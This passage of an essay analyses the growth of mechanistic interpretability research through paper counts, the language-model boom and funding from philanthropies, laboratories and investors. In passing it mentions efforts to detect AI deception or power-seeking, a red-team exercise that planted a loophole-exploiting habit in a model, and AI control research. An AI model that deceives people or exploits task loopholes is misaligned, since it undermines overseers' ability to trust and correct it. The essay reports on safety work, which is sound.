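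Those 160 papers outnumber the 143 submissions to the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop the following year, so a modest migration from the older community could have visibly raised the newer one's figures. But many of the 160 have little to do with a model's internals, because Mosbach and colleagues include any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave. For 2023 they also count a broad EMNLP track on language modelling as interpretability, which probably inflates the growth rate. However, their count leaves out BlackboxNLP, the machine-learning conferences and the forums, so it understates the number of people working on the subject.

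The older research was also well known. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine-translation paper from that year, and only the tracks on ethics and on large language models scored higher. Among papers at the two conferences, 63% of the citations to interpretability research came from other subjects. Of 138 people who answered a survey, 133 thought the research was important, although 61% of respondents didn't work on it. People who care about interpretability were probably more likely to respond, so the citation figures are better evidence.

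Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newer community with interpretability's recent popularity, which seems only partly right. The ACL track and most of the BERT research came before Olah's group published anything on language models, and interpretability was already a large topic at NLP conferences in 2020.

### After 2024

Calderon and Reichart's data stop in June 2024, before the workshop's submissions rose from 143 to 801. We therefore can't tell from their count whether the steepest part of the growth was older research under a new name.

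*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts papers by topic and reports that mechanistic interpretability grew 3.7-fold to 100 papers across three venues in 2025, while no similar topic shrank to compensate. If researchers had only relabelled existing work, one might expect probing or another neighbouring subject to lose papers.

This is evidence against pure relabelling, but it isn't strong, because the neighbouring subjects were growing too. Suppose a subject with 100 papers a year would have grown to 200, but 60 of those papers were published under the new name instead. The subject would still grow from 100 to 140. Several subjects could each lose a few papers in this way without shrinking.

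### What the newcomers added

The newer community brought more than a new name, since many of its members had never worked on interpretability before. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe one training programme, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), as a key point of entry since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. These people weren't relabelling earlier work, so their arrival is real growth in the number of researchers.

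Much of the earlier research tested whether a model encoded some linguistic property. Researchers in the circuits programme also studied how particular components combine to carry out a computation, and were especially interested in why one neuron responds to unrelated things. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newer community's work on attention heads has backed its claims with causal tests more often than earlier studies did. NLP researchers have since adopted the circuits approach, so some who renamed their work also changed it. This makes it hard to separate converts to the new approach from people who only relabelled their work.

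The two literatures have begun to merge. *ADAG* (2026), a paper on describing circuits automatically, traces the study of circuits in language models to both the causal experiments of Vig and Geiger and Olah's work on vision. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that the clash between the communities led both to re-examine and combine their methods. If so, each group may have become more productive by learning from the other, which is the kind of effect increasing returns requires.

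The timing suggests that relabelling explains less of the growth in workshop submissions than of the growth in papers found by searching for the name. Geiger and Mor Geva, who had both published interpretability research at NLP venues, were among the seven organisers of the first workshop in 2024. That same year, Saphra and Wiegreffe described the older community as having already embraced the term. Many of the NLP researchers who wanted to join could therefore have done so by the first workshop, which received 143 submissions. Later adoption of the name probably accounts for only a small part of the increase of 658 submissions by 2026.

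## Did the large language model boom carry the field?

The workshop grew while machine learning was also growing quickly and turning towards large language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2025 language models were the largest topic at the main conferences. If interest in these models increased work on every related subject, mechanistic interpretability could have grown severalfold without its researchers making one another more productive.

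The boom could have made the field grow by creating demand. Chatbots now write code and answer medical questions, so regulators, users and AI companies have more reason to want explanations than when the main opaque systems were image classifiers.

The boom could also have increased the supply of researchers. Many students took up machine learning because of language models, and some of any large intake will end up studying what happens inside the models, even if the subject is no more attractive than before. If one newcomer in a hundred does so, ten thousand newcomers add a hundred researchers.

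The boom also led most researchers to study the same kind of model, the transformer. In 2016 one group might have worked on a recurrent network for translation and another on an image classifier, and findings about one rarely applied to the other. Now a tool written for one transformer often works on another after small changes, and researchers can look for a known circuit in a new model.

These routes affect different parts of the formula Y = A × N^b. Demand and new arrivals raise N, the number of researchers. A common architecture raises A, because each person gets more done at any field size. It may also raise b, because one researcher's tools are more useful to others when they all study similar models. So a common architecture could produce a pattern that looks like increasing returns, and partly is, even though the cause came from outside the field.

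### The field's share of all papers

The most useful yearly counts are in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, for which Rasul Khanbayov and Hasan Kurban collected 80,814 papers from the 2017 to 2025 main programmes of five conferences. These were ACL (language), CVPR (computer vision), and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (machine learning generally). A program extracted key phrases from each paper's title and any author-supplied keywords, then matched them to a fixed vocabulary, so that "LLM" and "large language model" counted as one family.

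| Year | All papers | Papers with a language-model keyword | Papers on mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | under 340 | not given |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | 13 |
| 2024 | 14,399 | not given | 27 |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | 100 |

The reported 3.7-fold growth in mechanistic interpretability papers took place in one year, from 2024 to 2025. The total number of papers grew 1.4-fold in that year, so the field's share rose about 2.7-fold, from 0.19% to 0.51%. At its 2024 share, the field would have had 37 papers in 2025 instead of 100. Its share has risen 4.7-fold since 2023. Growth in the total number of papers therefore explains only a small part of the rise.

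Counts this small vary by chance. A standard calculation that accounts for this gives a growth in share of about 1.8 to 4.1 times between 2024 and 2025.

The total for all papers is also probably too high, because of its ACL count. Khanbayov and Kurban count 13,915 ACL papers from 2021 to 2025. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, used several overlapping databases and found only 5,124 in ACL's main programme from 2021 to 2026, or 9,175 with Findings, ACL's second tier of accepted papers. The two counts agree closely for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, so the error is probably in Khanbayov and Kurban's ACL figure. It may include workshop papers, though they say they left those out. Excluding ACL makes little difference, because the number of papers at the other four conferences grew 1.3-fold between 2024 and 2025, which would make the gain in share 2.8-fold instead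 of 2.7-fold.

Changes in where researchers publish are a harder problem. Jurgens found that, among new authors with at least three first-author papers on language, the share publishing mostly at general machine-learning venues rose from 5% of those who started in 2019 to 21% of those who started in 2024. Khanbayov and Kurban's five conferences don't include EMNLP or NAACL, two of the largest language conferences. An interpretability paper that would once have gone to EMNLP and now goes to ICLR therefore raises their count even though the amount of research hasn't changed. This has probably inflated the field's share somewhat, but the shift took years and can't explain a near-quadrupling in one year.

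The count also has the weaknesses of any search by name. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Olah as saying that "mechanistic interpretability" has become "an umbrella term for a variety of other things". The count also leaves out workshops, where new topics often appear first. Khanbayov and Kurban found 27 papers for 2024, while the field's own workshop accepted 93 that year. As researchers began to place such work at the main conferences, the count would have grown faster than the field.

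### Did it outgrow language-model research?

If the boom alone explained the field's growth, mechanistic interpretability should have grown about as fast as research on language models. The counts for 2023 and 2025 allow a comparison, because the field's growth between those years is the product of three factors.

| Change from 2023 to 2025 | Factor |
|---|---|
| Growth in all papers | 1.6 |
| Growth in the share of papers with a language-model keyword (7.8% to 18.8%) | 2.4 |
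| Growth in mechanistic interpretability papers per hundred language-model papers (1.4 to 2.7) | 2.0 |
| Growth in mechanistic interpretability papers (13 to 100) | 7.7 |

If mechanistic interpretability had only kept pace with language-model research, it would have grown from 13 papers to about 51. By this crude measure, the boom can account for half of the 2025 total. The remaining factor of about two needs another explanation, though the evidence for it is weak. With only 13 papers in the first year, chance alone leaves that factor uncertain, between about 1.1 and 3.5. The factor also doesn't strictly measure growth in the field's share of language-model research, since some mechanistic papers study vision models.

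Khanbayov and Kurban don't give the number of language-model papers for 2024, but *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides a separate count, drawn from 168,331 papers at 77 computer-science conferences. The researchers thought keywords would miss too much, so they used a small language model to classify each paper, from its title and abstract, as concerning large language models or not. Their total grew by a factor of 1.8, from 3,854 in 2023 to 7,109 in 2024. Mechanistic interpretability papers grew only slightly faster over the same period, by a factor of 2.1, from 13 to 27.

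If the language-model papers counted by Khanbayov and Kurban also grew 1.8-fold in 2024, they must have grown about 2.1-fold in 2025, when mechanistic interpretability grew 3.7-fold. Most of the field's growth relative to language-model papers would then have come in 2025. Authors submitted papers to that year's conferences between roughly the autumn of 2024 and the following spring, before AI-written manuscripts flooded the 2026 workshop, and the papers had to pass peer review. AI writing tools are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the 2025 jump.

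### Submissions to ICML

The number of accepted papers depends partly on how many a conference chooses to accept, so submissions are a useful check. ICML, which hosted the field's workshop in 2024 and 2026, lists 24,661 submissions to the main programme in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026), a research group's announcement of an accepted paper, gives a lower figure of 23,918, perhaps because it excludes withdrawn papers.

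There is no official submission total for 2024. ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2024) reports more than 2,600 accepted papers and an acceptance rate of 27.5%, which implies about 9,500 submissions. The *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* from Paper Copilot, an independent tracker, lists 9,653. Whichever figures one uses, submissions rose between 2.5 and 2.6 times in two years.

The workshop's submissions grew by a factor of 5.6 over nearly the same period, about 2.2 times as much as ICML's. Leaving solo-authored papers out of the workshop's totals lowers that figure to 1.8. This is probably too low, because ICML must also have received plenty of AI-assisted papers. Dividing by ICML's growth already removes what AI tools added everywhere, and leaving out solo papers removes some of it again. But a workshop that takes four-page papers may attract more hasty work than a main conference, so 2.2 may be somewhat too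 high.

This comparison works only for the first and last editions of the workshop. The 2025 workshop's deadline was in August, between the deadlines for ICML 2025 and ICML 2026, and ICML's submissions doubled between those two conferences. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,107 submissions for 2025, only a quarter more than in 2024.

ICML's attendance and workshop proposals also grew. More than 20,000 people attended in person in 2026, compared with a total of 9,095 in person and online in 2024. Neu and Paquette (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, report 247 workshop proposals, up from about 150 the year before. They accepted 44, including the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop.

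However, machine learning was growing quickly long before ChatGPT. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, growth of about 26% a year. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, accepted papers grew by about 29% a year from 2017 to 2022 and 31% a year from 2022 to 2025. Growth had slowed to about 17% a year between 2019 and 2022, so the boom may have revived it. But much of the boom's effect was to change what people worked on. The share of papers with language-model keywords rose from under 4% in 2022 to almost 19% in 2025.

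### The field is older than ChatGPT

Olah's group had already published its papers on transformer circuits and induction heads when ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT can't have started the field.

This doesn't rule out an effect from language models in general. Papers on them quadrupled from 503 in 2019 to 2,027 in 2022, by Xia and colleagues' count, which includes models such as BERT. BERT had already set off a wave of interpretability research among NLP researchers when OpenAI released GPT-3, a much larger model, in 2020. By the time Olah's group turned from images to text in 2021, language models had become one of the most important things in AI to understand. The boom may have shaped the field's choice of subject well before the public noticed it.

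Papers with a language-model keyword surged in 2023, and papers on mechanistic interpretability surged in 2025. One would expect a delay of about two years if newcomers drove the growth, since a doctoral student who started in autumn 2023 might submit a good first paper a year later. One would also expect it if the field grew through its own recruitment, with the people it trained in 2023 bringing in others in 2024.

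They do count against the idea that a common architecture triggered the growth. Transformers were already standard in language research by about 2020, which would fit a steady rise from then on better than a jump in 2025. The shared architecture probably still made the later growth easier. Khanbayov and Kurban note that transformers and their variants also brought language-model methods into computer vision, so the same tools could be used on a growing range of models.

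### Topics that gained and topics that didn't

Some language topics did not grow during the boom. Neural machine translation, once one of ACL's defining subjects, peaked at 64 papers in 2019, and Khanbayov and Kurban find that its count has been flat since 2022. The number of papers on named entity recognition (finding the names of people and places in text) stayed low and stable. Papers on word-sense disambiguation and discourse parsing levelled off or declined.

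One plausible reason is that the boom made some of these specialties less necessary, since a general language model can translate and pick out names without a separate system for each job. Some of the flatness may also come from relabelling, if researchers who would once have written about neural machine translation now describe their papers as work on language models. By contrast, every new model gave mechanistic interpretability researchers something else to explain.

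Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025 with little help from language models. Papers on reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, grew 8.7-fold from 2017 to 2025, only slightly faster than the 8.1-fold growth in all papers.

Khanbayov and Kurban also list young topics that grew especially fast between 2024 and 2025. Mechanistic interpretability is among them, but not near the top.

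| Topic | Papers in 2024 | Papers in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 47 | 216 | 4.6 times |
| Retrieval-augmented generation (models that look up documents before answering) | 22 | 97 | 4.4 times |
| Language-model agents | 12 | 51 | 4.3 times |
| Video generation | 20 | 84 | 4.2 times |
| Flow matching (a way to train generative models) | 30 | 118 | 3.9 times |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 27 | 100 | 3.7 times |
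| Scaling laws (how performance changes with size) | 19 | 63 | 3.3 times |

They picked these topics because they were growing fast, so the table doesn't show what happens to a typical one. It does show that growth of this speed from a few dozen papers is fairly common. Altogether 126 topics met their criteria for a possible surge, which include growth of at least 2.5 times in one of the last two years. Anyone who takes the field's rise as a sign of increasing returns would have to explain why video generation, with no comparable tradition of shared tutorials and training programmes, rose just as quickly. (Or else argue that it has increasing returns too.)

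The boom also favoured some subjects far more than others. Xia and colleagues found that by 2024 language models were the subject of over 60% of papers at language conferences, around 20% at machine-learning conferences and very few at theory conferences. At least 60 of the workshop proposals for ICML 2026 had some version of "agentic AI" in the title. Newcomers could choose among many popular subjects, and mechanistic interpretability isn't an easy choice. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka say it is small compared with the rest of explainable AI because dissecting a complex model takes expertise and effort.

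Even closely related subjects did not grow together during the boom. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) used keywords to count papers at six AI conferences. Papers on transparency and explainability rose from 231 in 2022 to 393 in 2023, then fell to 355 in 2024, while those on security and safety almost doubled in 2024, from 276 to 521. The fall may have more to do with NeurIPS than with explainability, because the share of NeurIPS papers on any responsible-AI subject dropped from 13.8% to 9.0% that year. Still, the boom did not increase explanation research everywhere. The rise in safety research may be more relevant to mechanistic interpretability, since many of its researchers took up the subject because they feared advanced AI.

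### Sustained by the boom, or part of it?

Khanbayov and Kurban think most fast-growing topics owe their momentum to language models, whereas mechanistic interpretability is "sustained by that wave rather than being part of it". They argue that as models enter medicine, law and national security, knowing why a model produced a particular output becomes a safety and regulatory requirement, so demand for explanations grows with the models' importance. They expect the field's output to rise more slowly and for longer than that of other topics, perhaps to between 300 and 500 papers a year by 2027.

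The argument is reasonable, but the only direct evidence offered for it is the paper counts and the absence of a similar topic in decline. The available evidence suggests lukewarm demand from businesses. Stanford HAI reproduces a 2024 McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents called explainability a relevant risk for their organisation, and 31% said they were working to reduce it. Explainability ranked seventh of 13 risks, well behind cybersecurity at 66%. However, companies that use AI are not the main employers of mechanistic interpretability researchers, and demand from a few AI laboratories could matter more than demand from the hundreds of firms surveyed.

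Their own test also casts doubt on their forecast. They applied their criteria for a coming surge to the data as of 2022 and found 71 topics that met them. Only 19 of those, about one in four, had at least tripled their 2022 count by 2025. That is twice the rate for topics in general, but still low, and 300 papers by 2027 would be a tripling in two years.

If mechanistic interpretability is part of the large language model boom, it should stall when the boom does, whereas if the boom merely sustains it, it should keep growing for as long as people use the models. These predictions differ only once the number of papers on language models stops growing, and between 2023 and 2025 that number was still doubling every year.

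## Did money from philanthropies and laboratories drive it?

The language-model boom can account for about half of the field's accepted papers in 2025, though paper counts are a crude measure. Money is an obvious candidate for some of the rest, because full-time researchers need somebody to pay them. Philanthropies and public agencies make grants, usually for one project over a year or two. AI laboratories pay salaries year after year and provide computing power. Venture capitalists buy shares in companies and expect a return.

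Money can make a field grow without increasing returns. In the formula Y = A × N^b, a grant that pays a new researcher's salary raises N and one that buys computing raises A, and b can stay at 1 in both cases. But a foundation may also fund a subject because it is already popular, in which case the grants are a result of the growth rather than its cause. To tell which came first, we need to know the dates of the grants as well as their size.

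### The philanthropic grants

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2021 it invited proposals to study deep learning systems in ways that might help with alignment, the problem of making highly capable AI systems do what their designers intended. Anyone could apply for up to $1 million over up to two years.

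The funder offered interpretability as one of its research directions and had Chris Olah write the description, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) posted on the Alignment Forum as *Interpretability*. Olah asked for research that maps a network's parameters to algorithms a person can understand, with methods that don't assume in advance what the network computes. He preferred a rigorous account of one small part of a model to a loose account of the whole. The workshop's later rules on scope were much broader.

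The awards followed in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* first put the total at $14,459,002, which Open Philanthropy had raised to $15,700,072 by March 2024. The later list has 23 recipients. Five are under interpretability: David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Surya Ganguli and Roger Grosse, all at universities. Eight are under truthful and honest AI, seven under better ways of using human feedback, two under measuring and forecasting risks, and one under "other".

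Open Philanthropy doesn't report how much each direction received. If the recipients got equal amounts, about $683,000 each, interpretability received $3.4 million, or 22% of the money. The original list had 24 names, and under the same assumption the six that seem to belong to interpretability would have received $3.6 million.

Open Philanthropy then made several separate grants for interpretability. Its pages don't always give a date, and a few of the details below come from Longterm Wiki, an outside site that copies the funder's records. Open Philanthropy made three later awards to Bau's university, including *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* records an award to Christopher Potts at Stanford.

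| Recipient | Amount | Period | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern University (David Bau) | $562,128 | 2 years | November 2022 | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR.AI | $100,000 | not given | March 2023 | Longterm Wiki |
| Northeastern University | $116,072 | not given | September 2023 | Open Philanthropy |
| Harvard University (Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas) | $1,000,000 | 2 years | January 2024 | Open Philanthropy; date from Longterm Wiki |
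| Northeastern University (David Bau) | $1,095,017 | 2 years | 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford University (Christopher Potts) | $743,500 | not given | April 2025 | Longterm Wiki |
| EleutherAI (Nora Belrose) | $2,642,273 | 4 years | not given | Open Philanthropy |
| Guide Labs | $750,000 | 18 months | not given | Open Philanthropy |
| Atticus Geiger's research group | $737,000 | 2 years | not given | Open Philanthropy |
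| Leap Labs | $230,000 | not given | not given | Open Philanthropy |

These ten grants add up to $8.0 million, but three of them are a poor fit for mechanistic interpretability. Leap Labs worked on "model agnostic" methods, which apply to any kind of model and so usually don't examine its internals. FAR.AI's grant paid for an attempt to design a new, more interpretable network, and Guide Labs was to build tools for diagnosing errors. Without those three, the total is $6.9 million.

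But the list is incomplete. Geiger's grant also covered course materials and a mentorship programme, and Open Philanthropy has paid for separate training programmes such as MATS. Other charities gave smaller sums. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that charities linked to effective altruism had distributed "millions" for this research, citing Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The Long-Term Future Fund typically gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000. Grants of that size add little to the total, but one can support an independent researcher for several months.

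### How many researchers could the grants support?

The interpretability share of the 2021 call and the ten later grants total about $11.4 million. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, including overheads and some computing, that would pay for about 57 full-time researcher-years.

The field's total effort is harder to estimate. Insiders' impressions suggest that the field grew at a steady percentage rate from five people in 2020 to 200 in 2025, which would mean about 360 researcher-years of work from 2022 to 2025.

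| Assumed cost of a researcher-year | Researcher-years from $11.4 million | Share of the field's effort, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (closer to a doctoral student) | 114 | 31% |
| $200,000 | 57 | 16% |
| $300,000 | 38 | 10% |

The shares are a little too high for these grants, since recipients will have spent some of the money after 2025, but too low for philanthropy as a whole, because they leave out the training programmes and the smaller funds. I would not put much weight on the exact percentages, since both "five" and "200" are somebody's impression.

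The average also hides a big change over time. On the same growth path, the field had about 22 people in 2022. The interpretability awards from the 2021 call, spread over two years, could have paid eight or nine full-time researchers, more than a third of the field. By 2025 the same eight or nine would have been about 4% of it. Philanthropic money could therefore have mattered a lot at the start but little by the time the counts began rising quickly.

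Even the early effect may be smaller than calculated. The five people on the later list already had university posts, and some would have studied the insides of neural networks without the grant. For those researchers, the money paid for students who would have joined them anyway, or freed other funds for their groups to spend on something else.

### Interpretability's share of a growing budget

Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety then rose steeply, but interpretability did not obviously get more than its share. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited applications for technical safety research, with about $40 million to spend over five months and more available if the proposals were good. It listed 21 research areas in five clusters, with a star on those the staff were most eager to fund and a dagger on those for which they would set a high bar.

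| Cluster | Areas | Starred | Daggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning (finding inputs that make a model misbehave) | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Model transparency, the cluster that contains interpretability, has the most areas but only one of the eight stars. The funder gave that star to practical applications because it judged that they "have so far been limited" and that methods that look inside a model had seldom outperformed those that don't. Its staff also wanted research on features to diversify beyond sparse autoencoders, which they called the most widely studied approach.

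If the $40 million had been split equally among all 21 areas, the seven on model transparency would have received $13 million. If it had gone only to the starred areas, model transparency would have received $5 million. At $200,000 per researcher per year, that would pay for 25 to 67 researcher-years. The upper figure is generous, since two of the seven areas are about getting models to do more of their reasoning in ordinary language, which is a way to avoid having to interpret their internals.

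The whole budget is much larger than this call. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page advertising a fellowship with the funder, lists over $150 million in grants from the technical safety team in 2025.

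The Harvard and Northeastern grants from 2024 total $2.1 million, or 1.2% of that year's $168 million. Counting all four undated grants as 2024 grants raises the share to only 3.8%. Interpretability researchers must also have benefited from broader grants to safety organisations, but the direct share looks small.

The largest recent awards went elsewhere. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, 14 times the $11.4 million above, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, known for its work on AI control (limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do), and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A further $10 million is to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute.

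Coefficient Giving's commitments are rising about sixfold from 2024 to 2026, and submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop rose 5.6-fold over the same period, but this similarity is weak evidence that the money drove the submissions. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, after authors had already submitted that year's 801 papers, so a good part of the 2026 money can't have affected the 2026 count. Most of what did arrive in time was for other research.

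### Public money and a newer foundation programme

The largest single grant for interpretability came from the US government. In 2024, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University, more than the ten philanthropic grants combined. The money supports the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared platform on which American researchers can run large language models and see their internal computations. NSF said that academia had no such capability.

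The $9 million would pay for 45 researcher-years at $200,000 each, but Northeastern is using it to build infrastructure, so the direct effect is on A. A student who would have spent weeks getting a large model to run, or who could not have afforded the hardware, can start on the experiment. Like a tutorial, the platform may also produce some real increasing returns, because its cost is largely fixed. It came too late to explain the field's early growth, and platforms take time to build before anyone can publish with them.

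Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, came later still. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* describes a pilot programme that offers $300,000 to $1 million per project, over one to three years, for methods that detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models. Proposals were due on 26 May 2026. The programme may add to future growth, and a few people may have written papers to strengthen their applications, but the grants themselves did not contribute to the rise to 801 submissions.

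### What the laboratories paid for

AI companies were paying for this research before any of the grants. Google and then OpenAI employed Olah before he helped found Anthropic. Amodei says in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the founders made interpretability central to the new company's direction.

The inventory of AI safety organisations lists 40 people at Anthropic, which is an upper limit on the size of its interpretability team in 2025. At $200,000 each, 40 people would cost $8 million a year, as much as the ten philanthropic grants in total, and a leading AI laboratory pays a good deal more than $200,000 per person. Amodei says that Google DeepMind and OpenAI also do some interpretability work, but he doesn't give the size or cost of any of these teams.

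Laboratory salaries probably supported more full-time researchers than grants did. If Anthropic had 40 researchers and the whole field had a couple of hundred, Anthropic employed about a fifth of the field, and the rest worked elsewhere or had no employer.

The laboratories' published results may have mattered more than their headcount. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that Anthropic's work often sets the community's agenda, as it did with sparse autoencoders. Once a laboratory had paid for the original experiments, a university student could extend them with very little money. The laboratory's work made other researchers more productive, but this effect depends on the quality of one well-funded group and would exist whether the field had fifty members or five hundred.

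Most of Amodei's reasons for spending the money concern safety. Developers can't rule out dangerous behaviour in a system whose workings they don't understand, and if a model were deceiving people, its outward behaviour would be poor evidence of that. He hopes eventually for a check, like a brain scan, that would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power and show where users could trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. He also mentions commercial uses. The law requires an explanation for some lending decisions, which rules out opaque models. Anthropic means to use interpretability to gain an advantage in such industries, and he tells competitors who dislike the idea to invest more in interpretability themselves.

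Amodei wrote in an essay that Anthropic was "doubling down" and wanted interpretability to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. The essay is good evidence of the company's intentions but weaker evidence of its spending. Amodei was also recruiting, since the essay mentions open jobs on the team and describes the moment as an ideal time to join the field.

### Venture capital

Amodei added that Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups. One was Goodfire, which builds tools for inspecting and editing models. Goodfire announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors, and a $150 million round in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

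Those sums are much larger than the grants. At $200,000 per researcher-year, $200 million would pay for 1,000 researcher-years, nearly three times the field's estimated effort from 2022 to 2025. But a company spends its capital over time, and it has to pay for computing, engineers, sales staff and offices as well as research. Goodfire and Transluce, another organisation that studies models' internals, had 44 people in total in the 2025 inventory.

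Venture capital also came too late to explain much of the growth. Investors funded Goodfire after sparse autoencoders had worked on large models, and the second round closed only about three months before the 2026 workshop's deadline. The money may have affected people's expectations sooner than their employment. A student choosing a thesis topic in 2025 could see for the first time that a company outside the big laboratories might hire her to do this work.

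### Which came first?

| Period | Money | The field |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2021 | OpenAI, then Anthropic, employs Olah's group | A handful of people; first circuits in vision models |
| Late 2021 to 2022 | Open Philanthropy's call and $14.5 million of awards, perhaps a quarter of it for interpretability | Anthropic's papers on transformer circuits and induction heads |
| 2023 to 2024 | Grants of up to $1.1 million to Northeastern and Harvard; NSF's $9 million | 13, then 27 papers at five main conferences; 143 workshop submissions |
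| 2025 | Open Philanthropy's $40 million call for all technical safety research; Goodfire's $50 million | 100 conference papers; 320 workshop submissions |
| 2026 | Goodfire's $150 million; Coefficient Giving on track for over $1 billion across AI safety | 801 workshop submissions |

The 2022 awards came before the growth by about as long as grants take to produce papers. A professor who won a grant in April 2022 might take on a student that autumn or the next, and the student might publish a first good paper in 2024 or 2025. This timing fits a surge in 2025, but the arrival of students whom ChatGPT drew into machine learning could also explain one.

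The 2025 call can't have caused the jump in that year's conference papers, because its main application deadline was 15 April 2025 and researchers had submitted those papers by the end of that spring. It could have increased submissions to the 2026 workshop, because the funder aimed to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal. The 2025 workshop received 320 papers when the field had about 200 people, or 1.6 per person. If the 25 to 67 researcher-years from the call had all fallen in the following year and produced papers at that rate, they would have added 40 to 107 submissions, compared with an actual increase of 481. Most of the money would have lasted longer than a year, so the true contribution was probably near the low end of that range or below it.

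Sceptics can also object that the money followed results, and the funders' own words support them. In 2021, Olah could already point to a reverse-engineered circuit of about 50,000 parameters and an image model in which researchers understood about 30% of the neurons. He told applicants that fully understanding one modern network "might make society much more willing to invest in this kind of reverse engineering".

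Amodei describes the same order of events. He says that understanding a model's insides had long felt like a distant goal, until several recent breakthroughs convinced him it was within reach. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one of its commercial models and had begun tracing how features combine into a chain of reasoning. In one exercise, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

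I think the objection is right about 2025 and 2026 but only partly right about the beginning. The results that persuaded later funders came from salaried researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the sequence was roughly salaries, then results, then grants and investment. This is feedback, in which success attracts money and money attracts people. But it doesn't need output per researcher to rise, because one striking paper from a team of fifteen can impress a funder.

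Snodin and Kinniment's funding threshold for technology fields is a rough benchmark for that early stage. It is $1 million a year in 1990 dollars, or about $2.2 million in 2022 dollars. The interpretability part of the 2021 call came to around $1.7 million a year, slightly below the threshold, but the cost of employing a dozen people at Anthropic would have been enough to pass it. Mechanistic interpretability therefore fits their pattern, though the pattern is only a correlation.

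Growth this fast clearly did not require money from safety philanthropists. The number of conference papers on video generation and on flow matching grew slightly faster in 2025 than the number on mechanistic interpretability, and funders worried about AI risk had no particular reason to support either subject. Companies did have reasons to fund both, so this comparison is evidence against philanthropy as the main driver but provides little evidence about industry money.

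The field also kept growing as a funder's enthusiasm for it fell. Saphra and Wiegreffe had warned in 2024 that people worried about AI risk might turn away from mechanistic interpretability, and that its generous funding and other resources could then disappear. Open Philanthropy did become less enthusiastic about it in 2025, at least relative to other safety research, but workshop submissions still rose 2.5-fold by the next edition. This is only suggestive evidence against funding as the driver, because Open Philanthropy's total budget doubled in 2025, and interpretability could have received a smaller share but more dollars.

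### Does targeted money move researchers?

We can't tell from the timing what researchers would have done without the money. To find out, we need a setting where some researchers had more reason than others to change direction. The economist Kyle Myers studied one in medicine in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020). The US National Institutes of Health funds most applicants on topics they choose themselves, but it also sets money aside for particular topics and invites applications. Myers measured how close each scientist's earlier work was to an advertised topic, and how the decision to apply depended on that closeness and on the money available.

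Myers found that scientists needed a substantial amount of expected funding to change direction even slightly. He also found that targeting may be worth the extra cost, since the scientists who pursued targeted grants tended to be more productive.

For mechanistic interpretability, this suggests that grants of a few hundred thousand dollars mostly reached people who were already close to the subject. The recipients fit that description. Geiger was already doing this kind of research in 2020, well before his grant, and Bau received successive awards for the same line of research. The money probably paid for more of the work they were already doing, perhaps under a newly fashionable name.

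But Myers studied established biomedical scientists, who may have to give up a laboratory, specialised equipment and a reputation to change topic. Many people who entered mechanistic interpretability were students or software engineers who had no research speciality to abandon and needed only a laptop and some rented computing time. It should take much less money to move them. A grant can also move people who never applied for it, because a professor can use it to offer a place to a student who would otherwise have gone into another area, such as video generation. Measuring only whether the professor changed topic would miss this effect.

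## Did open model weights make it possible?

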